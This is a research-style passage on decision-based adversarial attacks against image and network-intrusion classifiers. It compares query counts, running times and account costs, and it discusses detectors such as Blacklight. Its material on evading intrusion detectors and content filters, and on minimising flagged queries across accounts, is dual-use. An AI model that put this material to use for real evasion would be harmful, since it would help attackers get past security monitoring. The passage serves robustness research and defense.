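The accuracy of HopSkipJump's estimate of the right direction depends on the number of random probes divided by the number of features, d. With 22 features, the 100 probes in its first round typically give a direction only about 30 degrees off, if the boundary is flat. Matching that accuracy on an ImageNet image would take about 680,000 probes, so a few hundred provide very little information about the right direction.

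The published convergence proofs also depend on d. They concern g(θ), the distance to the boundary in the direction θ, and show how quickly its gradient shrinks as the attack runs. A gradient of zero means that no slight turn would bring the boundary closer. For OPT, Cheng and colleagues proved that after T iterations the squared length of the gradient is, on average, at most of order

d/T.

An input with ten times as many features may therefore need ten times as many iterations. The proof assumes that the slope of g changes gradually as the direction turns. It also assumes that the attack measures distances precisely enough, and the required precision increases with d.

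For Sign-OPT, Cheng and colleagues proved a bound on the length of the gradient, without squaring it. It is of order

√(d/T) + d/√Q,

where Q is the number of probes per iteration. The √(d/T) part matches OPT's rate. The d/√Q part does not shrink however long the attack runs, and keeping it constant when d doubles would take four times as many probes per iteration. The experiments used 200 probes throughout. This proof also assumes a gradually changing slope. In addition, it assumes that the slope never exceeds some fixed limit and that errors in the estimated gradient are symmetrical, with small errors more likely than large ones.

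These bounds are too loose to predict query counts. To guarantee a given gradient length, Sign-OPT would need a number of labels proportional to d³, while OPT would need a number of distance searches proportional to d. The bounds therefore strongly favor OPT on large images, but Sign-OPT needed far fewer queries in the experiments. The proofs also guarantee only that small changes in direction stop helping, so a much closer adversarial example may lie in a completely different direction.

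For a blind search over signs, the growth with d is much steeper. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* analyses an attacker who draws random directions made of +1s and −1s until one roughly agrees with the gradient. The number of draws that guarantees a cosine of ζ, except with probability δ, is

−ln(δ) × e^(Cdζ²),

where C is a constant of at least 1. Even with C = 1, an even chance of reaching a cosine of just 0.1 on a picture with 3,072 numbers takes about 15 trillion draws. With 22 features, two or three draws are enough. RayS avoids most of this growth on pictures by flipping whole blocks of signs.

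Measurements on images also suggest that fewer features help. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on several datasets and reported the median L2 distance after different numbers of queries:

| Data | Numbers per input | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 3,072 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
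| ImageNet, ResNet | 150,528 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The distance after 1,000 queries was 1.7 times the distance after 20,000 on MNIST, about four times on CIFAR-10 and about 12 times on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the query budget depends on the number of features and the smoothness of the boundary.

The datasets differ in other ways too, so the table can't isolate the effect of d. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images each contain 3,072 numbers, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. After 1,000 queries of a targeted attack on a ResNet, the median distance was 2.53 on CIFAR-10 and 6.12 on CIFAR-100. When OPT was used on boosted trees, its progress stalled earlier on MNIST than on HIGGS, even though HIGGS has only 28 features.

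### Searching fewer dimensions of the same picture

In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied the number of dimensions searched while keeping the classifier the same. Like the subspace attacks on ImageNet, their versions of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT choose a direction on a small grid and enlarge it to fit the image. A 4 × 4 grid with three colour values per cell leaves 48 numbers to search.

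They attacked 200 pictures from each dataset with 25,000 queries per picture and an L-infinity limit of 0.031. They then measured the area under the curve of success rate against queries, which is larger if the attack succeeds sooner or on more pictures. RayS scored 1.000 on every classifier, so the scores appear to be relative to the best attack and are safest to compare within a column. These are the scores for HopSkipJump:

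| Numbers searched | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0.485 | 0.342 | – | – |
| 192 | 0.804 | 0.574 | – | – |
| 768 | 0.950 | 0.720 | 0.890 | 0.777 |
| 3,072 | 0.967 | 0.537 | 0.950 | 0.771 |
| 12,288 | – | – | 0.947 | 0.655 |
| 150,528 | – | – | 0.832 | 0.344 |

Every reduction helped on ImageNet, and the smaller grids more than doubled the score on the adversarially trained classifier. The reductions all hurt results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, however. In a separate test on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, HopSkipJump succeeded within 40,000 queries on every picture when it searched all 3,072 numbers, but on only 47.2% when it searched 48.

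Poor gradient estimates do not explain that failure. By Garcia and colleagues' measure, the first estimate was closer to the true gradient with 48 numbers than with 3,072, as the theory predicts. But the smaller space contained fewer adversarial examples within the distance limit. Garcia and colleagues similarly found that coarse changes keep pictures closer to natural ones, but that adversarial examples are rarer among such changes.

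Their remedy is to start with a coarse grid and refine it when the coarse pattern stops explaining the labels well. This approach scored 0.907 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, much better than a fixed 4 × 4 grid but still worse than searching over every number. Sign-OPT gained almost nothing from smaller grids. On the ordinary ImageNet classifier, it scored 0.142 with all the numbers and 0.143 with 3,072. On CIFAR-10, every reduction made its score much worse.

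An attack that searches a picture in only 22 dimensions leaves out the rest, but a row with 22 features has no others to leave out. An attack on network traffic that can alter only 22 of a detector's 65 features is restricted much like an attack that uses Garcia and colleagues' coarse grids. It can estimate directions well among those 22 features, but the easiest ways to change the label may involve the other 43.

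### A schedule that ignores the number of features

Chen and colleagues use 100√t probes in round t, regardless of the number of input features. HEART, a wrapper around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), also starts with 100 probes and runs for 50 rounds by default. It caps each round at 10,000 probes, which the schedule would not reach until round 10,000. MindSpore's `mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack` module also multiplies a starting number by the square root of the round number and applies a cap, without using the number of features.

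Fifty rounds therefore use

100 × (√1 + √2 + ... + √50) ≈ 23,900

label checks for probes. The number of features affects only the distance searches, because HopSkipJump searches more precisely when d is larger. Chen and colleagues note that this makes the number of queries grow with the logarithm of d.

The table shows the result for the L2 version and counts one query per round for the step. The cosines are calculated for a flat boundary, and a cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate.

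| | 22 features | 3,072 features | 150,528 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical cosine in round 1, with 100 probes | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Typical cosine in round 50, with 707 probes | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Queries per distance search | 7 | 18 | 26 |
| Total queries in 50 rounds | 24,300 | 24,900 | 25,300 |

The ImageNet picture has about 6,800 times as many input values as the 22-feature row, yet a full run on the row uses only 4% fewer queries. The row needs far fewer probes for a good estimate, but the attack's schedule still requires almost as many. The average of 54,093 queries that HopSkipJump used on network flows therefore does not show that flows are hard to disguise.

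Other attacks also have defaults that affect the query count but do not change with the number of features. Sign-OPT measures the distance to the decision boundary in 100 random directions before its first update, which would take about 1,000 queries if each search took ten. In Foolbox, the Boundary Attack runs for up to 25,000 steps by default, but stops earlier if it converges. GeoDA, another label-only attack, has a default limit of 4,000 iterations, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation.

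Software can make the problem harder to notice. In *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*, amir1m asked how to get the query count from ART. A respondent answered that the library had no counter and suggested counting calls to the classifier as a possible future feature. A researcher who instead calculates the count from the attack's settings will get the same number for every dataset.

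Pointwise, by contrast, needs fewer queries when the input has fewer features, because it handles one feature at a time. A pass over 22 features takes at most 22 resets, while a pass over every number in an ImageNet picture could take 150,528.

### Rules that remove acceptable answers

HopSkipJump may find a point that fools the classifier and is a small total distance from the original input but breaks a rule, for example by changing one feature by 25% when the limit is 20%. It then has to keep searching. If each candidate takes 500 queries and has an independent one-in-ten chance of obeying the rules, the attack needs 5,000 queries on average.

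The attacker can often check the rules without querying the target, so the extra queries come from the longer search. Some rules can shorten the search. If total debt must equal the sum of two other debts, the attack can calculate the total and search two features instead of three. If a row consists of three categorical features with four options each, there are only 63 other rows to try.

The evidence that rules increase query counts is weak. Cartella and colleagues, for example, ran their attacks with and without corrections for impossible values but reported no query counts.

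### Boundaries made of boxes

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its regions are boxes whose sides line up with the feature axes. Close to one side of a box, only one feature affects the label. Small changes to the input there reveal which feature it is, but slightly raising or lowering any other feature leaves the label the same.

In an invented example, a tree takes two features between 0 and 1. It returns "approve" if the first exceeds 0.5 or the second exceeds 0.3, and "reject" otherwise. The original input is (0, 0), and the attacker starts from (1, 0.4), which gets "approve". A distance search of ten queries stops at about (0.501, 0.200). The attacker then tries four probes of length 0.05:

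| Change | Point submitted | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the first feature | (0.551, 0.200) | approve |
| Lower the first feature | (0.451, 0.200) | reject |
| Raise the second feature | (0.501, 0.250) | approve |
| Lower the second feature | (0.501, 0.150) | approve |

HopSkipJump's formula turns these labels into a direction entirely along the first feature. The attack steps to the edge of the permitted range at (1, 0.2), and a search back towards the original ends near (0.501, 0.100). Further rounds bring the point closer to (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the original. The nearest approved inputs lie just beyond (0, 0.3), which is 0.3 from the original. The probes are too short to detect them, and each round moves the point further from them.

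A feature-by-feature search from the same start does better with its first query. Resetting the first feature gives (0, 0.4), which still gets "approve" and is 0.4 from the original. A binary search on the second feature, as in Foolbox's version of Pointwise, then reduces the distance to 0.301 in nine more queries.

The order of the resets matters. If the attacker resets the second feature first, the search ends at about (0.501, 0), no closer than HopSkipJump gets. Searching one feature at a time also works poorly when the boundary slopes and many features contribute to it. If 22 features on the same scale have equal influence, crossing the boundary by changing only one of them requires 4.7 times the L2 distance of changing all of them slightly.

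Boosted trees combine many small steps, so their boundaries look more like staircases. A probe shorter than a step detects only one feature, while a longer one can detect the overall slope. HopSkipJump may therefore work on one boosted-tree model but perform poorly on another, depending on the probe length relative to the step size.

The theory also gives weaker guarantees for trees. In a two-dimensional example, Cheng and colleagues showed that the distance g(θ) remained continuous for boosted trees. But its slope changes suddenly at the corner of a box, which violates the assumption behind the d/T bound. If g is continuous but its slope may change abruptly, their bound on the number of iterations rises from order d/δ² to order d²/δ³, where δ is the target length of the gradient. With 22 features and δ = 0.1, these expressions equal 2,200 and 484,000, but neither is a forecast because the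 bounds also contain unknown constants.

g can even be discontinuous. A line that just misses the corner of a small box may extend much further before the label changes than one that hits it, so a tiny change in direction can make g jump. OPT's query counts on HIGGS show that attacks can still make progress on boosted trees, but they don't show how many queries the same attack would have needed against a smooth classifier on the same rows.

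### Mixed units and categories

In a random probe, a change of one unit counts the same in every feature. Suppose a flow has 22 features, including a duration in microseconds and a packet count between 0 and 1,000. The starting flow lasts ten seconds longer than the original, and the other differences are small. HopSkipJump sets the probe length to 1/22 of the distance between the two flows, or about 455,000 units. A random direction spreads this length over all the features, so each one, including the packet count, changes by about 97,000 units.

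The duration changes by about a tenth of a second, which is reasonable. The packet count goes far outside its range, so clipping moves it to 0 or 1,000. The resulting labels show how the classifier treats extreme packet counts, but provide little information about the boundary near the current flow. Without clipping, the attack would submit impossible counts. The lack of clipping may explain why, in Silva and colleagues' experiment, HopSkipJump put 247,739 in a column that should have held 0 or 1.

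Dividing each feature by its range reduces the problem. The estimate gets worse because of clipping and because boundaries bend within the length of a probe. With a flat boundary and no clipping, random probes would measure the boundary's direction equally well in any units.

Categorical fields make the number of features ambiguous. A row with 21 numeric fields and one category with 70 options has 22 fields but 91 columns after one-hot encoding. On average, 77% of a random probe's squared length goes into the category's 70 columns. If the attack then restores a valid category, a small change to those columns usually disappears and the label stays the same. Testing the other 69 options directly would take at most 69 queries.

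### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Of these explanations, the fixed schedule has the strongest support, because it follows from the algorithm and matches the query totals in several experiments. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of the number of dimensions, but only on images and by restricting the search. The effects of rules, trees and scaling on query counts are inferences from how the attacks work.

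A controlled experiment could change each factor separately while keeping the same rows, starting points and goal. To vary only the number of columns, d, a researcher could add columns that the classifier ignores and give them the same values in the original and starting rows. The nearest adversarial example would stay at the same distance, but increasing d from 22 to 1,408 would reduce the typical cosine between a 100-probe gradient estimate and the true gradient from 0.87 to 0.21.

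| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of features | Add columns that the classifier ignores | The first success takes more queries |
| Fixed schedule | Record the first success as well as the end of the run | The first success comes long before the end, and the total barely changes with d |
| Feasibility rules | Run the attack with and without the rules | The first success takes more queries with the rules |
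| Tree-shaped boundaries | Replace the trees with a neural network trained to copy their labels | HopSkipJump needs fewer queries against the network |
| Mixed units | Put all numeric features on a common scale | HopSkipJump needs fewer queries after scaling |
| Categories | Switch whole categories instead of probing their columns | The first success takes fewer queries |

The distance limit would have to allow the same real changes before and after scaling, or the experiment would change the attack's goal as well as the units. The network that copies the trees might also have a decision boundary closer to the original rows or further from them, so the researcher should compare rows whose nearest known adversarial example is about equally far away under both classifiers.

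Running Pointwise alongside HopSkipJump would make the test of tree-shaped boundaries more informative. If HopSkipJump struggles because trees divide the input space into boxes, replacing the trees with a network should help it much more than it helps Pointwise. The experiment should also combine the changes, because their effects may not be additive. For example, a rule that fixes several features might do little harm on a smooth boundary but keep the attack from reaching the only nearby box in a tree.

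## How long do the attacks take to run?

The best-known decision-based attacks can take less than half a second per table row when the classifier runs on the researcher's own computer. Silva and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds for HopSkipJump and 0.4 for the Boundary Attack. A long attack can take most of a day against a system that answers one query per second. Running time is hard to predict from the number of queries because an attack can send some queries together but has to send others one at a time.

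Running time has four parts:

- Model evaluation is the time the classifier takes to label the inputs.
- The attack's own computation includes drawing random directions. HopSkipJump's first 100 probes take about 15 million random numbers for an ImageNet picture, but only 2,200 for a row with 22 features. BayesOpt's statistical model also takes a lot of computation between queries.
- Validity checks range from rounding a number to running an altered program to see if it still works.
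- Waiting for the target's response takes almost no time in a laboratory, but it can take longer than everything else combined against a real system.

### Batching

A call to a classifier usually has a fixed overhead, however many inputs it contains. Suppose that overhead is 10 milliseconds and each input adds 0.01 milliseconds. A single call with 1,000 inputs takes 20 milliseconds. A hundred calls with one input each take about 1,000 milliseconds, which is 50 times as long for a tenth of the queries.

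In its first round on an ImageNet picture, HopSkipJump uses 100 probes, 26 queries for a distance search and one for the step. It can send all the probes in one call, which takes 11 milliseconds at these speeds. The other 27 queries each depend on an earlier answer, so it must send them one at a time, which takes 270 milliseconds. The probes make up 79% of the queries but take 4% of the time. In a full run of 50 rounds, HopSkipJump sends about 25,300 queries in 1,400 calls and takes 14 seconds, compared with over four minutes if it sent them one by one.

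An attacker can also save time by sending more queries in fewer calls. A binary search of ten queries needs ten calls. Two calls can reach the same precision if the first tests 31 evenly spaced points along the line and the second tests 31 more within the stretch that contains the boundary. This uses 62 queries but takes 21 milliseconds instead of 100.

### The AURORA experiment

Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a tabular classifier and combines the results into a robustness score. They tested it on 1,000 network flows from the GeNIS dataset. The target was a boosted-tree detector built with CatBoost, which sorted flows into four classes and labelled 99.3% of the 1,000 correctly.

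The detector used only four features: the number of bytes the source sent, the longest gap between its packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The last two are categorical. The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the score-based attack ZOO ran with default settings. AURORA then repaired their finished rows by rounding numbers and restoring valid categories. The fourth attack, A2PM, chooses valid categories from the start.

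The table gives the time taken to attack the whole set of flows. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes a flow's label in any way, while a targeted attack has to get a malicious flow labeled "benign".

| Attack | Untargeted: time | Labels changed | Targeted: time | Malicious flows labelled benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2PM | 0.17 s | 89.2% | 0.16 s | 84.5% |
| ZOO | 2.2 s | 0% | 4.5 s | 0% |
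| HopSkipJump | 196 s | 42.9% | 163 s | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 422 s | 9.4% | 385 s | 12.2% |

In the untargeted test, HopSkipJump took less than half as long as the Boundary Attack and changed more than four times as many labels. It took 0.46 seconds per changed label, compared with 4.5 seconds for the Boundary Attack. ZOO was quick but changed no labels. It makes tiny changes to a feature and measures how the confidence score responds, but a tree model's score stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO's changes were probably too small to affect the score.

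The targeted results are closer to what an attacker wants, because the untargeted ones also count benign flows that the detector starts to flag and attacks that it mistakes for other attacks. The untargeted Boundary Attack changed 94 labels, but only 59 of those changes were from malicious to benign. When it targeted the benign label, it succeeded with 90 flows.

A simple explanation for the shorter targeted runs is that AURORA skipped the 263 flows that the detector already labelled benign. For each flow attacked, the targeted test took longer, at 0.22 seconds instead of 0.20 for HopSkipJump and 0.52 seconds instead of 0.42 for the Boundary Attack. Silva and colleagues instead attribute the shorter runs to the smaller set of possible changes.

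If HopSkipJump ran for its usual 50 rounds, it sent about 24,000 queries per flow, or more than 120,000 a second. Reaching that rate with a separate call for each query would be very hard. The repairs took very little time. HopSkipJump's untargeted run took 193 seconds without them and 196 with them. The Boundary Attack's targeted run was slower without them.

### Why A2PM is fast

Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, introduced A2PM, which makes random changes based on real data. For each class, it first records the range of every numerical feature and the combinations of categories that occur together. It then changes a number by

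(M − m) × ε,

where M and m are the largest and smallest recorded values and ε is a random fraction. If packet counts in a class run from 10 to 210 and ε is 0.1, the count goes up or down by 20, within the recorded range. For categories, A2PM copies another recorded combination. The user can lock a field such as the protocol, which limits the choice to combinations with the original value.

A2PM then checks the label and tries again if the flow hasn't fooled the classifier. It does no distance searches and estimates no gradients, so each attempt needs only one label per flow. Vitorino and colleagues allowed up to 50 iterations. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) allowed 30 attempts, and *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15 iterations. HopSkipJump uses more queries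 in its first round than any of these limits allow.

HopSkipJump took more than 1,000 times as long as A2PM in the AURORA experiment, but the two attacks had different goals. A2PM stops altering a flow once the classifier mislabels it, whereas HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack keep trying to bring the altered flow closer to the original.

A2PM also had information that the other attacks lacked. It needs a representative set of real records to learn its ranges and combinations, and Vitorino and colleagues gave it the same evaluation data that it attacked. The 0.17 seconds does not include collecting such records, which could take a real attacker far longer than running the attack.

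A2PM does not always succeed quickly either. On flows from CIC-IDS2017, a single iteration reduced a neural network's accuracy by about 15% and a random forest's by about 33%. But on IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, a random forest still detected about 86% of the malicious flows after 50 iterations of the targeted attack.

More complicated rules can slow A2PM down even when there are fewer features. A2PM took an average of 0.17 milliseconds to generate an example on CIC-IDS2017, which had 83 features after encoding, and 0.24 milliseconds on IoT-23, which had 42. Vitorino and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of locked categorical features in IoT-23.

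### How 81.8% became 0.12%

HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the labels before AURORA repaired its rows. Silva and colleagues reduced this figure to 0.12% by discounting results too far from the original flows.

AURORA's distance counts changed one-hot columns for categorical features and uses scaled differences for numerical ones. The threshold for a full score, about 4.03 here, allows two changed columns per categorical feature (one switch of category) plus a small amount for the numerical features. HopSkipJump's unrepaired rows had a typical distance of 147.22, largely because of the huge numbers in their category columns.

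Write T for the threshold and x for the amount by which the distance exceeds it. When x is larger than T, AURORA multiplies the success rate by

T / (20(x − T/2)).

With x = 143.19, this comes to about 0.00143, and 81.8% × 0.00143 is 0.12%. This score is heavily penalised, and because AURORA applies one discount based on a typical distance, it can't be used to work out how many individual flows were realistic or valid.

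The repaired rows had a typical distance of 4.0, just under their threshold of 4.05, and kept their full score of 42.9%. But a distance of 4 suggests that HopSkipJump typically changed both the protocol and the connection state. The repair makes each category valid on its own but doesn't check that the two can occur together, or that the flow would still carry out its attack. Some of the flows counted in the 42.9% may therefore be impossible to send. Silva and colleagues suggest that future work add rules about dependencies between features.

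### When HopSkipJump is slower

On NSL-KDD, an older public dataset of network connections, HopSkipJump used far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack but took much longer to run. The attacks targeted nine kinds of classifier, and each row had 121 columns after encoding.

The settings can explain why the ranking was the opposite of AURORA's. On NSL-KDD, the Boundary Attack had a limit of 50 iterations and a batch size of 128, while HopSkipJump used its defaults. Silva and colleagues used the defaults for both attacks, and the Boundary Attack's default limit can be far higher than 50.

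One iteration of the Boundary Attack can test many candidates, so even 50 iterations may use a lot of queries. With the timings in the batching example, 50,000 queries in batches of 128 would take 4.4 seconds. HopSkipJump would need about 24,500 queries for 50 rounds on a row with 121 columns, but these would take 6.7 seconds because they require about 650 calls instead of 391.

Both attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time against eight of the nine classifiers on NSL-KDD, all except a type of support vector machine. The attacks did not have to obey any rules about which connections are possible, so the closest comparison in AURORA is with the unrepaired rows, where HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the labels and the Boundary Attack 68.8%.

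### Solving constraints

Enforcing rules that link several features can take much longer than rounding. CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, enforces such rules with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. CaFA is a white-box attack, so its total running time is a poor guide to how long decision-based attacks take, but an attacker could apply the same solver to rows produced by any attack.

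CaFA first finds rules in a sample of real data. Each rule lists conditions that cannot all hold at once. This step needs to run only once per dataset, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible conditions. Ben-Tov and colleagues limited the running time by restricting the kinds of comparison a rule could make, and used about 5,000 of the rules.

After CaFA alters a row, the solver checks it against the rules. If the row breaks any, the solver can change up to half of the features to fix it. A binary search finds the smallest number of features the solver has to change.

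Ben-Tov and colleagues timed the attacks on 500 rows, one row at a time, and averaged the times over three datasets. CaFA took roughly as long as PGD, a standard gradient attack that doesn't enforce the rules, although the solver was a notable bottleneck. The solver slowed CaFA less in a version that changes fewer features. On a dataset of phishing pages, 50% of that version's rows obeyed all the rules before the solver ran, compared with 19% for the ordinary version.

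On the phishing data, the solver raised the share of rows that both fooled the classifier and obeyed the rules from 19% to 67% for the ordinary version, and from 47% to 59% for the version with fewer changes. But it also pushed some rows back across the decision boundary, so the share of rows the classifier mislabeled in the ordinary version fell from 99.8% to 78.5%.

Obeying the rules also did not guarantee a usable result. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build altered versions of 11 real phishing pages by hand. Changes made with the solver were no easier to carry out than changes that were only limited in number, because the rules had missed some of the finer relationships between features.

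Running time matters to defenders too, because adversarial training needs many altered examples. Ben-Tov and colleagues warn that running CaFA on every batch of training data could make such training impractical. A2PM can make simpler examples by changing each malicious flow once. In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, this added only a few seconds, a negligible amount compared with the time to train the classifier.

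### Waiting for responses

Zhang and colleagues reported that Pointwise averaged 357 queries on network flows and HopSkipJump averaged 54,093. The table shows how long these attacks would take if each query had to wait for the previous answer, ignoring all other computation. One answer every 1/30 of a second matches the limit that Chen and colleagues reported for Google's image service.

| Time per answer | 357 queries | 54,093 queries |
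| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 0.4 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 1/30 of a second | 12 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 1 second | 6 minutes | 15 hours |
| 1 minute | 6 hours | 38 days |

Sending a query can itself take a long time. One malicious flow in Vitorino and colleagues' experiments came from Slowloris, an attack that holds connections to a web server open for as long as possible. The flow lasted 109 seconds, and A2PM increased this to 119. If the detector classifies a connection only after it ends, 357 queries of 109 seconds each, sent one after another, would take almost 11 hours, and 54,093 would take 68 days.

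Sending queries in parallel would help HopSkipJump much more than Pointwise. A full HopSkipJump run of 100 rounds on these flows uses about 68,000 queries, which would take almost 19 hours at one answer per second. If the system could answer all of a round's probes within one second, each round would take 9 to 12 seconds: 1 for the probes, 7 to 10 for the distance search and 1 for the step. The run would then take 15 to 20 minutes. In Pointwise, each reset depends on whether the previous one worked, so its 357 queries would still take about six minutes. HopSkipJump would therefore take about three times as long as Pointwise.

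## When does query cost matter more than the final success rate?

Query cost matters more than the final success rate when the target limits, charges for or detects queries, especially if all the attacks being compared would eventually succeed. The final success rate matters more when queries are nearly free or a single success is very valuable.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), two decision-based attacks both succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, but the Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and NES took 325,200, about 22 times as many. DPAttack and RayS likewise both eventually succeeded on every ImageNet image, but within 50 queries DPAttack had succeeded on more than three times as many images as RayS. If the target cuts users off after 50 queries, only the success rate up to that point matters.

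However, success rates do not always converge. Under an L-infinity limit, HopSkipJump succeeded on far fewer ImageNet images than RayS even with 10,000 queries each, so the final success rate still matters when comparing them.

### Pricing the queries

A plain query count treats every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for filters that look for forbidden content, because a flagged upload can get an account suspended. They propose this formula:

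cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags. Every query has a base cost c₀, which covers expenses such as fees and bandwidth. A flagged query also has a penalty c_flagged.

The table shows how many flagged queries the attacks on ImageNet made. A query counts as flagged if it returned the picture's original label. The last column assumes that a service closes an account after 50 flagged queries.

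| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged | Accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT (L2) | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% | 100 |
| Boundary Attack (L2) | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% | 77 |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% | 31 |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 1,752 | 953 | 54% | 20 |
| HopSkipJump (L-infinity) | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% | 36 |
| RayS (L-infinity) | 328 | 244 | 74% | 5 |

HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would get 19 accounts closed, and the attacker would need a twentieth account to finish. Close to half of its queries are flagged because it probes around a point on the decision boundary, so about half of the probes land on the side that gets flagged.

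The attacks rank in the same order here whether we count all queries or only flagged ones, but the gaps between them change. The Boundary Attack used less than half as many queries as OPT in total, but only 23% fewer flagged ones. Compared with Sign-OPT, it used 1.6 times as many queries in total and 2.5 times as many flagged ones.

Under the rules that Debenedetti and colleagues consulted in 2023, Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while a Facebook user could put 1,000 photos in an album and a Twitter user could post 2,400 times a day. They estimate from such figures that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. This is an educated guess, since the platforms publish little about their filters, and it assumes that setting up accounts is the attacker's main expense.

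Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of explicit images, the usual version of RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account can make seven flagged queries, the usual version needs 25 accounts and the modified one needs 12. Under the cost formula, the modified version has the lower total cost, despite its extra queries, whenever the penalty for a flagged query is more than about 0.92 times the base cost.

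An attack can also send too many ordinary queries in order to avoid flagged ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that some attacks designed to avoid flagged queries send about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. Suppose a platform closes an account after ten violations and allows each account 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches either limit. The 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the million ordinary ones would use up about 400.

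Salmani and colleagues therefore let the cost ratio take any value. They set the cost of an ordinary query to 1 and the cost of a flagged query to c*:

total cost = N_flagged × c* + N_ordinary

This is the earlier formula in different units, with c* = 1 + c_flagged/c₀. Most attacks are designed as if c* were 1, and attacks that minimise only flagged queries are designed as if it were infinite. Salmani and colleagues designed attacks for a particular ratio, which reduced total cost or perturbation size by up to 40% in some settings. An attack that is best at one ratio may be a poor choice at another, so a ranking by cost needs to include the ratio used.

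### Limits and fees

The simplest way for a defender to slow an attack is to limit how often each account can send queries. With a limit of 100 a day, HopSkipJump's median of 1,752 queries would take 18 days, RayS's 328 would take four, and DPAttack's 39 would fit into one. The same limit applies to honest customers, some of whom may have thousands of pictures to label, and an attacker with several accounts can finish sooner.

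Fees alone do little to deter attackers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner put the price of Google's image service in 2019 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries cost $22 and the 325,200 queries of NES cost $488. Suya and colleagues' reasons why an attacker may have few queries include fees, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion, which may matter more than fees.

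### Detecting similar queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector for pictures that works much like the one Zhang and colleagues built for network flows. It calculates each new picture's average distance to the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the distance is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears its history. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures.

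In the experiment with two attacks, the Boundary Attack triggered an average of 288 detections for each success and NES triggered 6,377, almost exactly one for every 51 queries in both cases. The detector needs 50 saved queries before it can test the next one, so it evidently flagged every query it was able to test. The number of accounts the attacker lost was therefore proportional to the number of queries.

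Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried attacks designed to get around their detector. The most effective succeeded on 76% of pictures and triggered an average of 97 detections per success. They then considered an attacker who knew when the next detection would come and wanted to avoid them all. If the service stored each account's last 10,000 queries, the fees for one altered picture would rise from about $20 to about $1,500. If it instead stored every query for 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year.

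Those estimates assume that the attacker wants to keep a single account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with many accounts who continues on a new one after each ban. Its detector compares each query with recent queries from all users.

Blacklight first rounds the picture's colour values coarsely, which removes many tiny changes. It then uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, to convert short, overlapping stretches of the picture into codes. It keeps 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. If a new picture shares more than 25 codes with an earlier one, the service rejects it.

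Li and colleagues tested both detectors on CIFAR-10, with the service rejecting every query that the detector caught:

| Attack | Queries caught by the 2019 detector | Queries caught by Blacklight | Attack success against the 2019 detector | Attack success against Blacklight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |

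The 2019 detector clears its history after each detection, so it can catch at most one query in 51, or about 2%. This is enough if the attacker loses a hard-to-replace account with each detection, but only rejecting those queries barely slows the search.

On four image datasets, the Blacklight detector first flagged attacks after an average of 2 to 48 queries. It detected HopSkipJump after an average of 6 or 7 queries and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

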